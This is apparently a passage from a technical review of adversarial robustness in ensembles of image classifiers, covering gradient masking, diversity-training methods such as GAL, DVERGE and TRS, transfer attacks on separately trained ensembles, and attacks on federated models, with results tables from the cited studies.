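A defence masks its gradients if the gradient at an image does not help an attacker find nearby adversarial examples. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) describe gradient masking as one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective until someone breaks it.

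Ensembles are prone to this problem because combining the members' outputs can spoil the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues found an example in an ensemble based on error-correcting codes. Each member learns a different way to split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and the ensemble picks the class whose pattern of group memberships best matches the members' outputs. Its designers had reported almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. The software squeezed each member's score into the range from 0 to 1, then took logarithms twice, which made the gradients numerically unstable. After Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and chose a better loss, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to less than 5%.

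They also broke an ensemble of three networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision and decide by majority vote. A vote has no useful gradient, so they ran PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities. This objective doesn't exactly match the vote, which an attacker can win by fooling two confident members, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

A later defence shows how convincing masked gradients can look. "Ensemble everything everywhere", by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, combines layers of one network, not separately trained models. It feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and attaches a small classifier to each of several inner layers. A rule called CrossMax then merges the layers' scores:

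1. It shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's favourite class has a score of 0.
2. It shifts each class's scores so that the layer most in favour of that class gives it 0.
3. It gives each class its third-highest score across the layers, and the class with the best result wins.

No single layer can make a class win by giving it an extremely high score, which seems to fix the weakness of averaging scores. Attacks on the network also produced changes that looked like the attacker's target class, as researchers had seen before with truly robust models.

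Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its published code. They replaced CrossMax by a plain average, ran PGD on that version, and submitted the results to the real defence. In effect, they turned the defence into a surrogate for itself. They also averaged gradients over many draws of the random noise. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images, with a budget of 8/255 and each row adding to the one above it from the third row on:

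| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset with 100 classes. Choosing the more effective of this attack and a similar one for each image reduced accuracy slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%.

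A simple check would have revealed that the original attack missed many adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. The attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failures elsewhere were weak evidence of robustness.

Attacks can contain mistakes too. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, a programming error let their perturbations grow to as much as ten times the permitted size. Fort discovered the error. The corrected attack still broke the defence, and Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

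### Separating gradients and fragile features

ADP constrains what members predict on unmodified images, but that is weak evidence about how their predictions change under attack. Two other methods target the members' vulnerabilities more directly.

Kariyappa and Qureshi penalise members whose loss gradients point in similar directions. Their gradient alignment loss, or GAL, is

log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)),

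where the sum runs over all pairs of members and gₐ is the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the image. This is a smooth stand-in for the highest cosine between any two members. They add half of it to the members' average training loss.

With five members, the penalty is lowest when the cosine between every pair of gradients is −0.25. If the gradients are also equally long, they cancel exactly, and no direction of attack is left under the linear approximation.

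Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only against transfer attacks. Their attacker had no access to the target ensemble but trained a substitute of the same design on the same data. Under the most damaging of five attacks, with a perturbation budget of 0.03, an ordinary ensemble of five small CIFAR-10 networks had an accuracy of 8.6%, and a GAL ensemble had 50.0%. GAL lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%.

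DVERGE, the method of Yang and colleagues, tries to give each member different fragile features. It begins with ordinary trained networks and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick two training images, for example a cat and a ship.
2. Change the ship slightly, until a randomly chosen inner layer of one member responds to it much as it responds to the cat. The result still looks like a ship, but it contains the features by which that member recognises cats.
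3. Train each of the other members to call this image a ship.
4. Do the same with the features of every other member.

Member i minimises the sum of its losses Lᵢ(x′ⱼ, y_s) over all other members j, where x′ⱼ is the altered image made on member j and y_s is the class that the image still resembles. Yang and colleagues first considered rewarding member i for a high loss on "cat", but that reward has no upper limit and could have made training diverge.

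DVERGE nearly eliminated transfer between members. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one of three members also fooled another. For ADP the figure was 60–70%, and for two of the three GAL members, examples made on either one fooled the other more than 80% of the time. Transfer was occasionally high in larger DVERGE ensembles. With five members and a larger perturbation budget in training, 79% of the examples made on one member fooled one of the others.

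Yang and colleagues then attacked whole ensembles, either from surrogates or with full knowledge of the members. For transfer, they made up to 30 adversarial versions of each image and counted the ensemble as right only if it classified all of them correctly. These are the accuracies for five members:

| Training | Clean | Transfer from ordinary ensembles, 0.03 | Transfer from ensembles trained the same way, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
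|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.2% | 0% | 1.6% | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 91.1% | 33.3% | 9.2% | 32.2% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 47.7% | 5.2% |

DVERGE improved robustness considerably against an attacker with ordinary surrogates. About half of that improvement disappeared when the attacker also trained the surrogates with DVERGE, and almost all of it disappeared when the attacker had the members themselves. Even the three-member ensemble, in which at most 6% of adversarial examples transferred between members, was only 2.2% accurate in the white-box test. As with the four networks that Abdelnabi and Fritz trained together, examples that fool every member were common, but an attacker had to use all the members to find them.

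The ADP figures contain another sign of masked gradients. At a budget of 0.02, an eight-member ADP ensemble was 4.9% accurate under the white-box attack and 0.4% accurate under transfer. An attacker who knows the members could have used the same surrogates, so a proper white-box attack can never do worse than the transfer attack.

### Why low gradient similarity needs smoothness

GAL's weakness under white-box attack is what one would expect if gradients that cancel at the original image stop cancelling a short distance away. How quickly they stop cancelling depends on how smooth the models are. A model is β-smooth if moving the image by a distance d changes the gradient of its loss by at most βd, so a linear loss has β = 0.

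*TRS* turns this into a limit on the share of images for which one perturbation can push two models to the same chosen wrong class t. Let ε be the ℓ2 budget, B the greatest length of either model's gradient, and S the highest cosine between their gradients on any input. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. No direction lines up with both gradients better than the one halfway between them, whose cosine with each is √((1 + S)/2). For at least one of the models, the perturbation can therefore lower the loss for class t by at most εB√((1 + S)/2) + βε²/2.
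2. The perturbation can raise the same model's loss for the correct class by at most εB + βε²/2.
3. To succeed on that model, the attack has to bring the loss for t below the loss for the correct class. If the loss for t was at least ℓ before the attack, the loss for the correct class must already have been at least D = ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε².
4. Well-trained models rarely have such a high loss on unmodified images. If their average losses are ξ₁ and ξ₂, the share of images on which this can happen is at most (ξ₁ + ξ₂)/D, provided that D is positive.

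The reciprocal of the square root in step 1 is how many times as far an attacker has to move an input to fool two evenly matched linear members as to fool one. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker found the perturbation, so the limit also covers an attacker who knows both models.

Suppose that both models have an average loss of 0.05, that ℓ = 6, and that εB = 3. The limit then depends on similarity and smoothness like this:

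| Gradients | βε² | Largest possible share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | No limit |
| At right angles | 0 | 11% |
| At right angles | 0.5 | 26% |
| At right angles | 1 | No limit |

Orthogonal gradients give a useful guarantee here, but modest curvature is enough to remove it. Two wavy decision boundaries can run close together while their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere, and one perturbation will then cross both. The guarantee is also useful only for a narrow range of perturbation budgets. If the budget were slightly smaller, the attack would usually fail on either model alone, so the guarantee would hold even for identical gradients. It would no longer hold for orthogonal gradients if the budget were slightly larger.

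The training method in *TRS* adds a penalty for each pair of members:

λₐ · |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ_b · max(‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖).

The first term uses the absolute value of the cosine because minimising the cosine itself would push two members towards opposite gradients, making them contradict each other. The second finds the point near the image where the two gradients are longest and shortens them there. Shorter gradients throughout a region are a practical substitute for smoothness, which is hard to control directly.

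The tests in *TRS* include two reduced versions of this method. One uses only the cosine term, and the other adds a penalty on the length of the gradients at the image itself but not around it. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the one-step attack had a budget of 0.02:

| Training | One step | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine term only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine term and gradient length at the image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
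| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Full TRS method | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

With the cosine term alone, the ensemble looked fairly robust to a single-step attack, but PGD defeated it completely with half the budget. The ensemble's gradients differed at the points where the penalty measured them, but this gave no protection a few steps away. In transfer tests on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.06, the full method kept more than 25% accuracy, while every ensemble it was compared with kept less than 6%.

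### Diversity or stronger members

The smoothness term improves each member as well as the ensemble. If the loss changes slowly everywhere near an image, an attacker needs a larger perturbation to fool even one network. We therefore can't attribute the rise from 0.0% to 50.5% to diversity alone.

DVERGE raises the same question, since it trains every member on adversarial examples made for the others. *TRS* goes so far as to call it essentially adversarial training. Yang and colleagues' own comparison of inner layers is revealing here. When they always matched features in the deepest layers, examples transferred less between the members than when they used shallow layers. But the shallow layers produced members that were individually harder to fool, and the resulting three-member ensembles were more robust:

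| Layers used | Transfer attack, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow or middle | 50–51% | 37–39% |
| Deepest | 33–37% | 31–34% |

Lower transfer between members thus went along with lower accuracy for the ensemble, even against attackers who relied on surrogates.

Adversarial training is the most reliable way to strengthen an ensemble's members. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, apart from adversarial training, empirical defences like the one they tested have all been broken. In a test by Strauss and colleagues, an adversarially trained network kept 31% accuracy under an eight-step attack, while an ensemble whose members had trained on different random resamples of the data kept 72%. Later tests showed the opposite. Under Yang and colleagues' stronger attack with the same perturbation budget of 0.02, an ordinary ensemble of five fell to 0% accuracy, while an adversarially trained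 ensemble of five kept 59.5%.

Yang and colleagues also added DVERGE to adversarial training, which shows what diversity contributes once the members are strong:

| Members | Training | Clean | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Adversarial | 77.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |
| 3 | Adversarial and DVERGE | 81.4% | 71.4% | 44.1% |
| 5 | Adversarial | 78.6% | 69.6% | 48.5% |
| 5 | Adversarial and DVERGE | 83.4% | 73.2% | 42.2% |
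| 8 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| 8 | Adversarial and DVERGE | 85.0% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

Going from three to eight adversarially trained members raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at the standard perturbation budget of 0.03. Adding DVERGE improved clean accuracy and helped slightly against small perturbations, but it lowered accuracy by four to eight points at 0.03. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to limited capacity, since a small network that has to learn diverse fragile features has less capacity left for robust ones. The drop grows with ensemble size because more members make the DVERGE term larger relative to the adversarial term.

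The comparison is flawed because the two kinds of ensemble also trained on different adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues produced the examples by attacking the whole ensemble for adversarial training alone, but by attacking each member separately for the combined method. Examples made on the whole ensemble are closer to the final test, so some of the loss at 0.03 may come from this difference in training examples.

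Against attackers without access to the members, combining diversity with stronger members works better than either alone. Kariyappa and Qureshi strengthened the members by training them on adversarial examples from a separate, fixed network. Under the most damaging transfer attack at a perturbation size of 0.03, these ensembles kept 65.9% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for ensembles trained only with GAL, which separates the members' gradients. Using both methods raised accuracy to 71.3%.

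### Guarantees and smoother members

Attacks can show only that an ensemble is weak, since a better attack may always come along. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation within a given budget will succeed. The linear example extends to curved losses and shows what such a proof needs. Suppose that an ensemble averages scores, that every member has margin m over each wrong class, and that moving the image by a distance d changes the gradient of any member's margin by at most βd. After a perturbation of length ε, the average margin over a given wrong class is at least

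m − ε‖ḡ‖ − βε²/2,

where ḡ is the average of the members' gradients. The ensemble is safe for as long as this is positive. With m = 1 and gradients of length 1, the guaranteed distances are:

| Curvature β | One member | Five members, gradients at right angles | Five members, gradients that cancel exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.24 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

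Curvature reduces the benefit of diversity faster than it weakens a single member. At β = 2, orthogonal gradients add only 30% to the distance, and even perfect cancellation adds only about 60%. Large margins help in every case. To certify an ensemble of diverse members, designers therefore also have to make the members smooth and confident.

Existing certificates for ensembles don't isolate the effect of diversity either. Jonas and Evans could certify more digit images for their ten-network ensemble than for a single network, but each of the ten had to resist attacks on only one digit. This easier task made each network more robust on images of its digit.

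Making networks smoother can also undo some of an ensemble's diversity. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) limited how fast networks' outputs can change with their inputs. This made individual networks more robust, but adversarial examples transferred more readily between them, so an ensemble's robustness improved less than its members' did.

That is consistent with *TRS*, even though *TRS* recommends smoothness as a way to reduce transfer. *TRS* also proves a lower bound on transfer, which rises as the models' gradients become more similar and is tighter for smoother models. Gradient similarity therefore predicts transfer better when the models are smooth. Smooth models are hard to fool together if their gradients are orthogonal, but an attack on one will very likely work on another if training leaves their gradients similar.

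Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny responds with LOTOS, a training method that adds a form of diversity that does not depend on gradients at particular images. Each layer of a network amplifies some directions in its input more than others, and small perturbations do the most damage along the most amplified directions. For every pair of members, LOTOS pushes the most amplified directions of corresponding layers towards right angles to each other. A perturbation that grows in one member should then grow less in the others, while each member keeps the robustness it gained from being smooth.

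## Members with separate data and separate tuning

The ensembles in the last section needed a special training method to make their members differ. Members can also differ without one, for example when several organisations each train a classifier on their own data and share only its predictions. *Federated Inference* (2026) studies this arrangement and says the participants are likely to hold complementary data, since they would otherwise have little reason to collaborate.

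*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2025) reports the closest test of whether separate training protects such an ensemble. The attackers had no access to any member and relied on surrogate models.

### Three kinds of ensemble

Andreina and colleagues built ensembles of three, five and seven members for CIFAR-10 and for FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They compared three kinds:

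- **Standard ensembles**, which they trained with publicly available code.
- **Separately tuned ensembles**, in which each member trains on its own share of the images, with no overlap. Each member also searches for the learning rate (the size of each training step), momentum and weight decay that work best on its share. All members have the same architecture, optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters) and scheduler (the rule for changing the learning rate during training).
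- **Varied ensembles**, which add random differences between members in architecture, optimiser, scheduler or any combination of these.

Andreina and colleagues tuned each member's settings in two rounds of up to 100 trial runs each, then trained the member for 200 passes over its share of the data. Every ensemble averaged its members' probabilities. The attacker had a budget of 8/255 and used the Common Weakness attack and two simpler attacks that each use part of its method. Each experiment ran five times, and on CIFAR-10 the attacker targeted all 10,000 test images.

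These are the CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy averaged over the three attacks. The varied ensembles in the table differ in architecture, optimiser and scheduler:

| Members | Standard: clean | Standard: robust | Separately tuned: clean | Separately tuned: robust | Varied: clean | Varied: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 31% | 87% | 60% | 85% | 66% |
| 5 | 94% | 35% | 84% | 70% | 85% | 67% |
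| 7 | 94% | 37% | 81% | 74% | 82% | 73% |

Training members on separate data with separate tuning roughly doubled robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by up to 13 points. Averaging over the attacks slightly understates the difference in robust accuracy, because a real attacker would choose the most effective attack. The most effective attack against standard ensembles was one of the simpler ones, and it left them with 26–29% robust accuracy. The varied ensembles in the table kept at least 65% under every attack.

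The figures depend on an unusual definition of robust accuracy. Andreina and colleagues count an image as robust if the attack leaves the prediction unchanged, even if that prediction was wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same class would therefore score 100%. One ensemble of seven, with varied architectures and optimisers, was 79% accurate on clean images and 80% "robust" against one of the attacks.

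This definition favours the separately trained ensembles, which make more mistakes on clean images. The share of images that an ensemble classifies correctly both before and after the attack is at least its robust accuracy minus its error rate on clean images. That share is between 55% and 73% for the varied ensemble of seven in the table, and between 31% and 37% for the standard ensemble of seven. The definition could therefore account for at most half of the 36-point difference.

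### What the regression attributes to tuning

To find out which differences mattered, Andreina and colleagues fitted a linear regression, which estimates how much each factor adds to robust accuracy when the others stay the same. For CIFAR-10 it comes to roughly

robust accuracy = 20.6 + 2.9 · N + 34.5 · T,

in percentage points, where N is the number of members and T is 1 for separately tuned or varied ensembles and 0 for standard ones. For five members this gives 35% without separate tuning and 70% with it, close to the measured values.

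Varying the architecture, optimiser or scheduler had no significant effect. The estimated effects were +0.8, −0.1 and −0.9 points respectively, and the 95% confidence interval for architecture extended only to 1.9 points. With five and seven members, the separately tuned ensembles were slightly more robust than those whose members varied in all three respects.

This fits the earlier linear account, in which members hinder an attacker with surrogates by differing from the surrogates, whether or not they differ from one another. Architecture may still matter in other ensembles. All the varied ensembles here also had separate data and separate tuning, so the regression measures only what varied architectures add to members that already differ in those ways.

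Tuning had no detectable effect on FashionMNIST, where the estimate was 0.3 points (p = 0.47, meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate at least this large 47% of the time). However, the attacks barely worked on that dataset. The regression estimate of robust accuracy for a standard ensemble of three is about 95%, so no change in training could have added more than about five points. The FashionMNIST result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the CIFAR-10 result.

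### Even and uneven shares

In most of their experiments, Andreina and colleagues gave each member an equal share of every class. To test non-IID data, they also divided each class among the members in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.9. Comparing the two splits makes it possible to separate the effect of differing class proportions from the effect of sharing no images, which is not possible in most experiments with Dirichlet splits.

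| Members | Even shares: clean | Even shares: robust | Uneven shares: clean | Uneven shares: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87% | 60% | 84% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% | 83% | 69% |
| 7 | 81% | 74% | 79% | 75% |

Uneven shares lowered clean accuracy by one to three points but made no significant difference to robust accuracy, where the estimated effect was 0.4 points (p = 0.855; 95% confidence interval −4.3 to +5.1). This rules out a large effect of this particular split, but not one of a few points.

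The null result is expected from the earlier argument about ideal classifiers, in which a different mix of classes shifts a member's decision boundary without changing the direction of its gradient. That argument fails when a class is missing from a member's data, but that rarely happens with an α of 0.9. Each of the five members gets 20% of a class on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A member gets fewer than 50 of a class's 5,000 images only about one time in twenty.

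A smaller α would make missing classes common and might change the result. The experiment also doesn't test members whose images of the same class look different, a difference that should matter more than the class mix. Work on federated models has found that uneven data does affect transfer.

### Averaging and voting

Andreina and colleagues also compared ways of combining the members, using ensembles with varied optimisers. Counting one vote per member instead of averaging probabilities lowered clean accuracy by one to three points and robust accuracy by one or two. Weighting each vote by the member's confidence lowered each by at most one point. In the CIFAR-10 regression, neither effect on robustness was significant (p = 0.086 and p = 0.498). On FashionMNIST, both effects were significant but only about half a point in size.

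Such small differences are unsurprising when the attacker has only surrogates. If the perturbation lowers all members' margins by similar amounts, the average and the vote fail at about the same point. These results don't show how the rules would compare against an attacker who knows the members.

### Tuning and data changed together

Andreina and colleagues attribute the 34.5 points to diverse training settings. But members of the separately tuned ensembles also trained on disjoint shares of the data, and therefore on far fewer images than members of the standard ensembles, and their settings came from a search instead of from public code. Every ensemble in the study had either both separate data and separate tuning or neither, so the regression can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

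The published paper is inconsistent about the standard ensembles' data. It says that members had disjoint data in every scenario, but it also attributes the standard ensembles' higher clean accuracy to each member having the complete dataset. The second statement is almost certainly right, because a member of a seven-way split has only about 7,100 images, and an ensemble of such members is unlikely to reach 94% clean accuracy.

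The effect of ensemble size is also hard to isolate. Going from three to seven members raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points per added member in the standard ensembles and by 3.5 points in the separately tuned ones. But in the separately tuned ensembles, each member's share of the data also shrank from a third to a seventh.

The extended version of the paper (2024) gives some evidence that the size of each member's share of the data matters. The cosine similarity between the gradients of individual members and those of the surrogates showed no clear pattern across architectures, optimisers and schedulers, but it tended to fall as the number of members grew. For ensembles that varied in all three respects, it was 0.028 with three members, 0.029 with five and 0.020 with seven. Adding members affects each one's training only by leaving it a smaller share of the data.

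### One setting for every member

No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment, but two of the three original researchers ran a follow-up that separates some of the causes. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) gave all members of an ensemble the same architecture and settings, then varied the settings one at a time. It did this for members trained on the full dataset, on disjoint even shares and on disjoint uneven shares, again with α = 0.9.

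They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the Common Weakness attack, using ten surrogates of various architectures, and kept the budget of 8/255 and the same definition of robust accuracy. They also tested a query attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses the ensemble's outputs to decide which to keep, with a limit of 500 queries per image. With a learning rate of 0.1, a typical choice for CIFAR-10, the results were:

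| Training data | Members | Clean | Robust: surrogates | Robust: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Full dataset | 7 | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| Even shares | 3 | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| Even shares | 5 | 89% | 45% | 45% |
| Even shares | 7 | 86% | 63% | 41% |
| Uneven shares | 3 | 90% | 21% | 42% |
| Uneven shares | 5 | 88% | 47% | 48% |
| Uneven shares | 7 | 84% | 65% | 41% |

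Splitting the data among seven members raised robust accuracy against surrogate-based attacks from 0% to 63%, even though every member had the same settings. A large gain therefore does not require diverse settings.

Separate data isn't necessary for robustness either. When Zimmer and Karame lowered the learning rate to 0.0001, a single network trained on the full dataset kept 48% robust accuracy, and an ensemble of seven kept 52%. Their clean accuracy fell to 83% and 87%, respectively.

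The follow-up's results mostly match the earlier null result on uneven data. With seven members, even and uneven shares gave nearly the same robust accuracy. With three members, uneven shares gave 14–21%, compared with 5–7% in four repetitions of the standard settings. The class mix may not be the reason for this difference, because clean accuracy was about two points lower in these ensembles and an uneven split leaves some members with much less data than others.

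Results for the standard ensembles also depend heavily on details of the set-up. The first study reported 31–37% robust accuracy for them, while the follow-up found 0% with the same attack and budget. That difference is as large as the regression's estimated effect of tuning.

### Comparisons at equal clean accuracy

Both a low learning rate and a small share of the data make members less accurate, which raises the question of how much separate data adds once accuracy is equal. Zimmer and Karame report enough results to check. They varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size (the number of images per training step). For several levels of clean accuracy, the table gives the highest robust accuracy against surrogates among all the ensembles that reached that level:

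| Clean accuracy | Full dataset | Even shares |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 27% | 1% |
| 91% | 32% | 44% |
| 89% | 51% | 54% |
| 87% | 52% | 61% |

Choosing the best result in each case favours lucky runs, so small differences mean little. Still, the advantage of separate data is at most 12 points at these levels, far less than at the standard settings, and at 93% separate data does worse.

Ensembles whose members train on separate data can also be easy to fool. With stronger weight decay, an ensemble of seven members trained on disjoint shares of the data was 89% accurate on clean images but had only 6% robust accuracy. An ensemble of five with the same clean accuracy, trained on the full dataset at a low learning rate, had 51%. Architecture also affects robustness. When Zimmer and Karame replaced their ResNet-18 networks with MobileNetV2, a smaller design, the robust accuracy of five members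 trained on uneven shares at the standard learning rate fell from 47% to 12%.

The gains from splitting may come from shorter training, since a member with a seventh of the images makes a seventh as many updates in each pass. In partial support of this, cutting the batch size from 128 to 32 images, which quadruples the number of updates, reduced the robust accuracy of seven members with even shares from 66% to 11%. But fewer updates can't be the whole explanation. Seven members with the full dataset and batches of 1,024 images make slightly fewer updates per pass than the split members do with batches of 128, yet their robust accuracy was also only 11%.

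The two studies suggest that tuning each member separately adds little robustness. Andreina and colleagues found 70% robust accuracy for five separately tuned members at 84% clean accuracy, and 74% for seven at 81%. In the follow-up, members with equal shares of the data and the same learning rate of 0.004 reached 66% and 70% at the same clean accuracies. The four-point difference could easily come from differences in surrogates or architectures.

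### Why a low learning rate stops transfer

Zimmer and Karame argue that a low learning rate makes a network less smooth, and that perturbations from smooth surrogates transfer poorly to rough targets. They measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the image and found that it increased as the learning rate fell.

Their proof supports only part of the argument. It uses the upper limit on transfer from *TRS*, but more curvature raises that limit and so allows more transfer. The limit also depends on gradient similarity, and the argument works only through that term. Zimmer and Karame found a median cosine similarity of about 0.25 between the gradients of a standard surrogate and those of targets trained with high learning rates, and nearly zero for targets trained with low ones.

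Roughness helps an attacker who can query the ensemble. As the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, the robust accuracy of a three-member ensemble with equal shares of the data rose from 7% to 62% against surrogate attacks but dropped from 48% to 20% against query attacks.

Zimmer and Karame also searched for settings that work against both surrogate and query attacks. When every member trained on the full dataset, their best ensemble had seven members and was 90% accurate on clean images. Its robust accuracy was 47% against surrogate attacks and 46% against query attacks. When members trained on uneven shares of the data, the best ensemble had three members and the same clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 51% against surrogate attacks and 47% against query attacks. Separate data made little difference once they had tuned the shared settings.

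### Stronger attackers

Neither study tested a white-box attacker. At a learning rate of 0.004, seven members with even shares kept 70% robust accuracy against surrogates and 38% against 500 queries. An attacker who has the members' parameters can run the same query search privately, so that ensemble's white-box robust accuracy can't be above 38%, and a gradient-based attack would probably bring it much lower. The white-box attacks of Yang and colleagues reduced the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 ensembles to zero, even at smaller budgets.

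Andreina and colleagues use the same rule that holds for linear models: the effect of a short step computed on a surrogate is proportional to the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. At cosines of 0.020 to 0.029, a first step computed from a member's own parameters is 35 to 50 times as effective against that member as one computed on the surrogate. Separate training may lower the cosine, but it does not by itself shorten the member's own gradient.

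Better surrogates could also reduce the measured robustness. In the follow-up, all ten surrogates had standard settings, so they differed from the members with low learning rates or small shares of the data. An attacker who guesses how the members were trained could train surrogates the same way, an approach that removed about half of DVERGE's protection.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found a similar effect for defended classifiers. Its attacker can choose between an ordinary surrogate and a defended one. Compared with using only ordinary surrogates, having this choice made the expected loss of accuracy 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10, an increase of 12.6 percentage points, and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet.

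### Experiments that would separate the causes

Researchers have tested some combinations of data and settings but not others. For five members and attacks from surrogates, the CIFAR-10 results are:

| Data for each member | Settings | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | Standard, shared | 96% | 0% |
| Full dataset | Low learning rate, shared | 89% | 51% |
| Own fifth | Standard, shared | 89% | 45% |
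| Own fifth | Tuned separately | 84% | 70% |
| Full dataset | Tuned separately | Untested | Untested |
| One fifth, the same for all | Standard, shared | Untested | Untested |

The first three rows come from Zimmer and Karame and the fourth from Andreina and colleagues.

The fifth row would isolate the effect of tuning. Researchers should compare its ensemble with one that also has the full dataset but gives every member the same tuned setting. If the two are equally robust, the benefit comes from the chosen values, not from differences between members.

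The last row would show whether separate data protects an ensemble because the members see different images or only because each sees fewer. If five members trained on the same 10,000 images also kept about 45%, differences between their data would have contributed almost nothing. If they kept close to 0%, those differences would be the main cause.

In both cases, researchers should compare ensembles with equal clean accuracy and, for each one, count only the images it classified correctly before the attack. The attacker's surrogates should be trained with the members' settings on similar amounts of data. Researchers should also run a white-box attack on the averaged probabilities with every test, because a training change that only makes the members unlike the usual surrogates would raise robust accuracy against those surrogates but leave it near zero against an attacker who has the members.

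## Attacks on a federated model by former participants

Organisations with separate data can use federated averaging to train one shared model instead of keeping separate classifiers. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) studied attacks on such a model by clients who had helped to train it. There is little work of this kind. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning on uneven data, found only a few attempts to strengthen attacks that alter a federated model's inputs.

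During training, the attackers use their own data and send honest updates. Afterwards they pool their data, train a surrogate on it and run PGD on the surrogate. Li and colleagues point out that the server can't tell these clients from the others, because they do nothing hostile during training. The review describes a defence that screens out adversarial clients by looking for unusual scores, but clients who attack only after training should pass.

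The attackers need a surrogate only if they can't copy the shared model when the server sends it out. Li and colleagues assume that the application encrypts or isolates the model, and they think that breaking into an app such as Google's Gboard keyboard would be much harder than training a surrogate. This assumption matters a great deal. In one test, the attackers had kept a copy of the model from 20, 40 or 60 epochs into a training run of about 75, and examples made on these copies fooled the finished model 90%, 91% and 95% of the time, respectively.

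### What weight averaging changes

A single model has one margin and one gradient on each image, so the attacker no longer has to work out how many members to fool. Differences between clients matter only in how they affect the model they train together.

For linear classifiers, averaging the clients' weights is the same as averaging their scores, because the average of wᵢ · x over all clients is w̄ · x, where w̄ is the average of their weights. If the clients' gradients partly cancel, the shared model therefore gets the same protection as an ensemble that averages their outputs.

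For neural networks, the two kinds of averaging agree only if the clients' parameters are close together. Let θ̄ be the average of K clients' parameters, let θ̄ + dᵢ be the parameters of client i, and let f be the score of some class. Then

(1/K) Σ f(x; θ̄ + dᵢ) ≈ f(x; θ̄) + (1/2K) Σ dᵢᵀH dᵢ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the parameters. The first-order terms drop out because the dᵢ add up to zero. Clients that have barely moved from their shared starting point therefore produce a model that behaves like an ensemble of them, but the members of that ensemble are nearly identical. Clients that have moved far apart differ more, but their averaged model may behave quite differently from an ensemble of them. In either case, the next round starts every selected client from the same parameters again, so the clients never become independently trained classifiers.

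### Transfer at equal clean accuracy

Li and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images at random among 100 clients, 500 per client. They trained a ResNet-50 by federated averaging and compared it with a centralised ResNet-50, trained on all the images in one place. They made the same comparison for the small convolutional network that McMahan and colleagues had used. The attack was PGD with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

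With full training, the centralised ResNet-50 was 95.2% accurate on clean images and the federated one 92.3%. To compare models at equal accuracy, the researchers stopped training each model at 90%, or 75% for the small network. They then measured the transfer rate, counting only images that both models classified correctly and on which the attack fooled the surrogate. They repeated the ResNet-50 test on a 200-class version of ImageNet, stopping training at 55% accuracy.

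| Surrogate | Target | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Small network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Federated | 71.9% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Centralised | Centralised | 91.5% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| Federated | Federated | 99.8% | 76.3% | 95.6% |
| Federated | Centralised | 97.7% | 71.8% | 86.7% |

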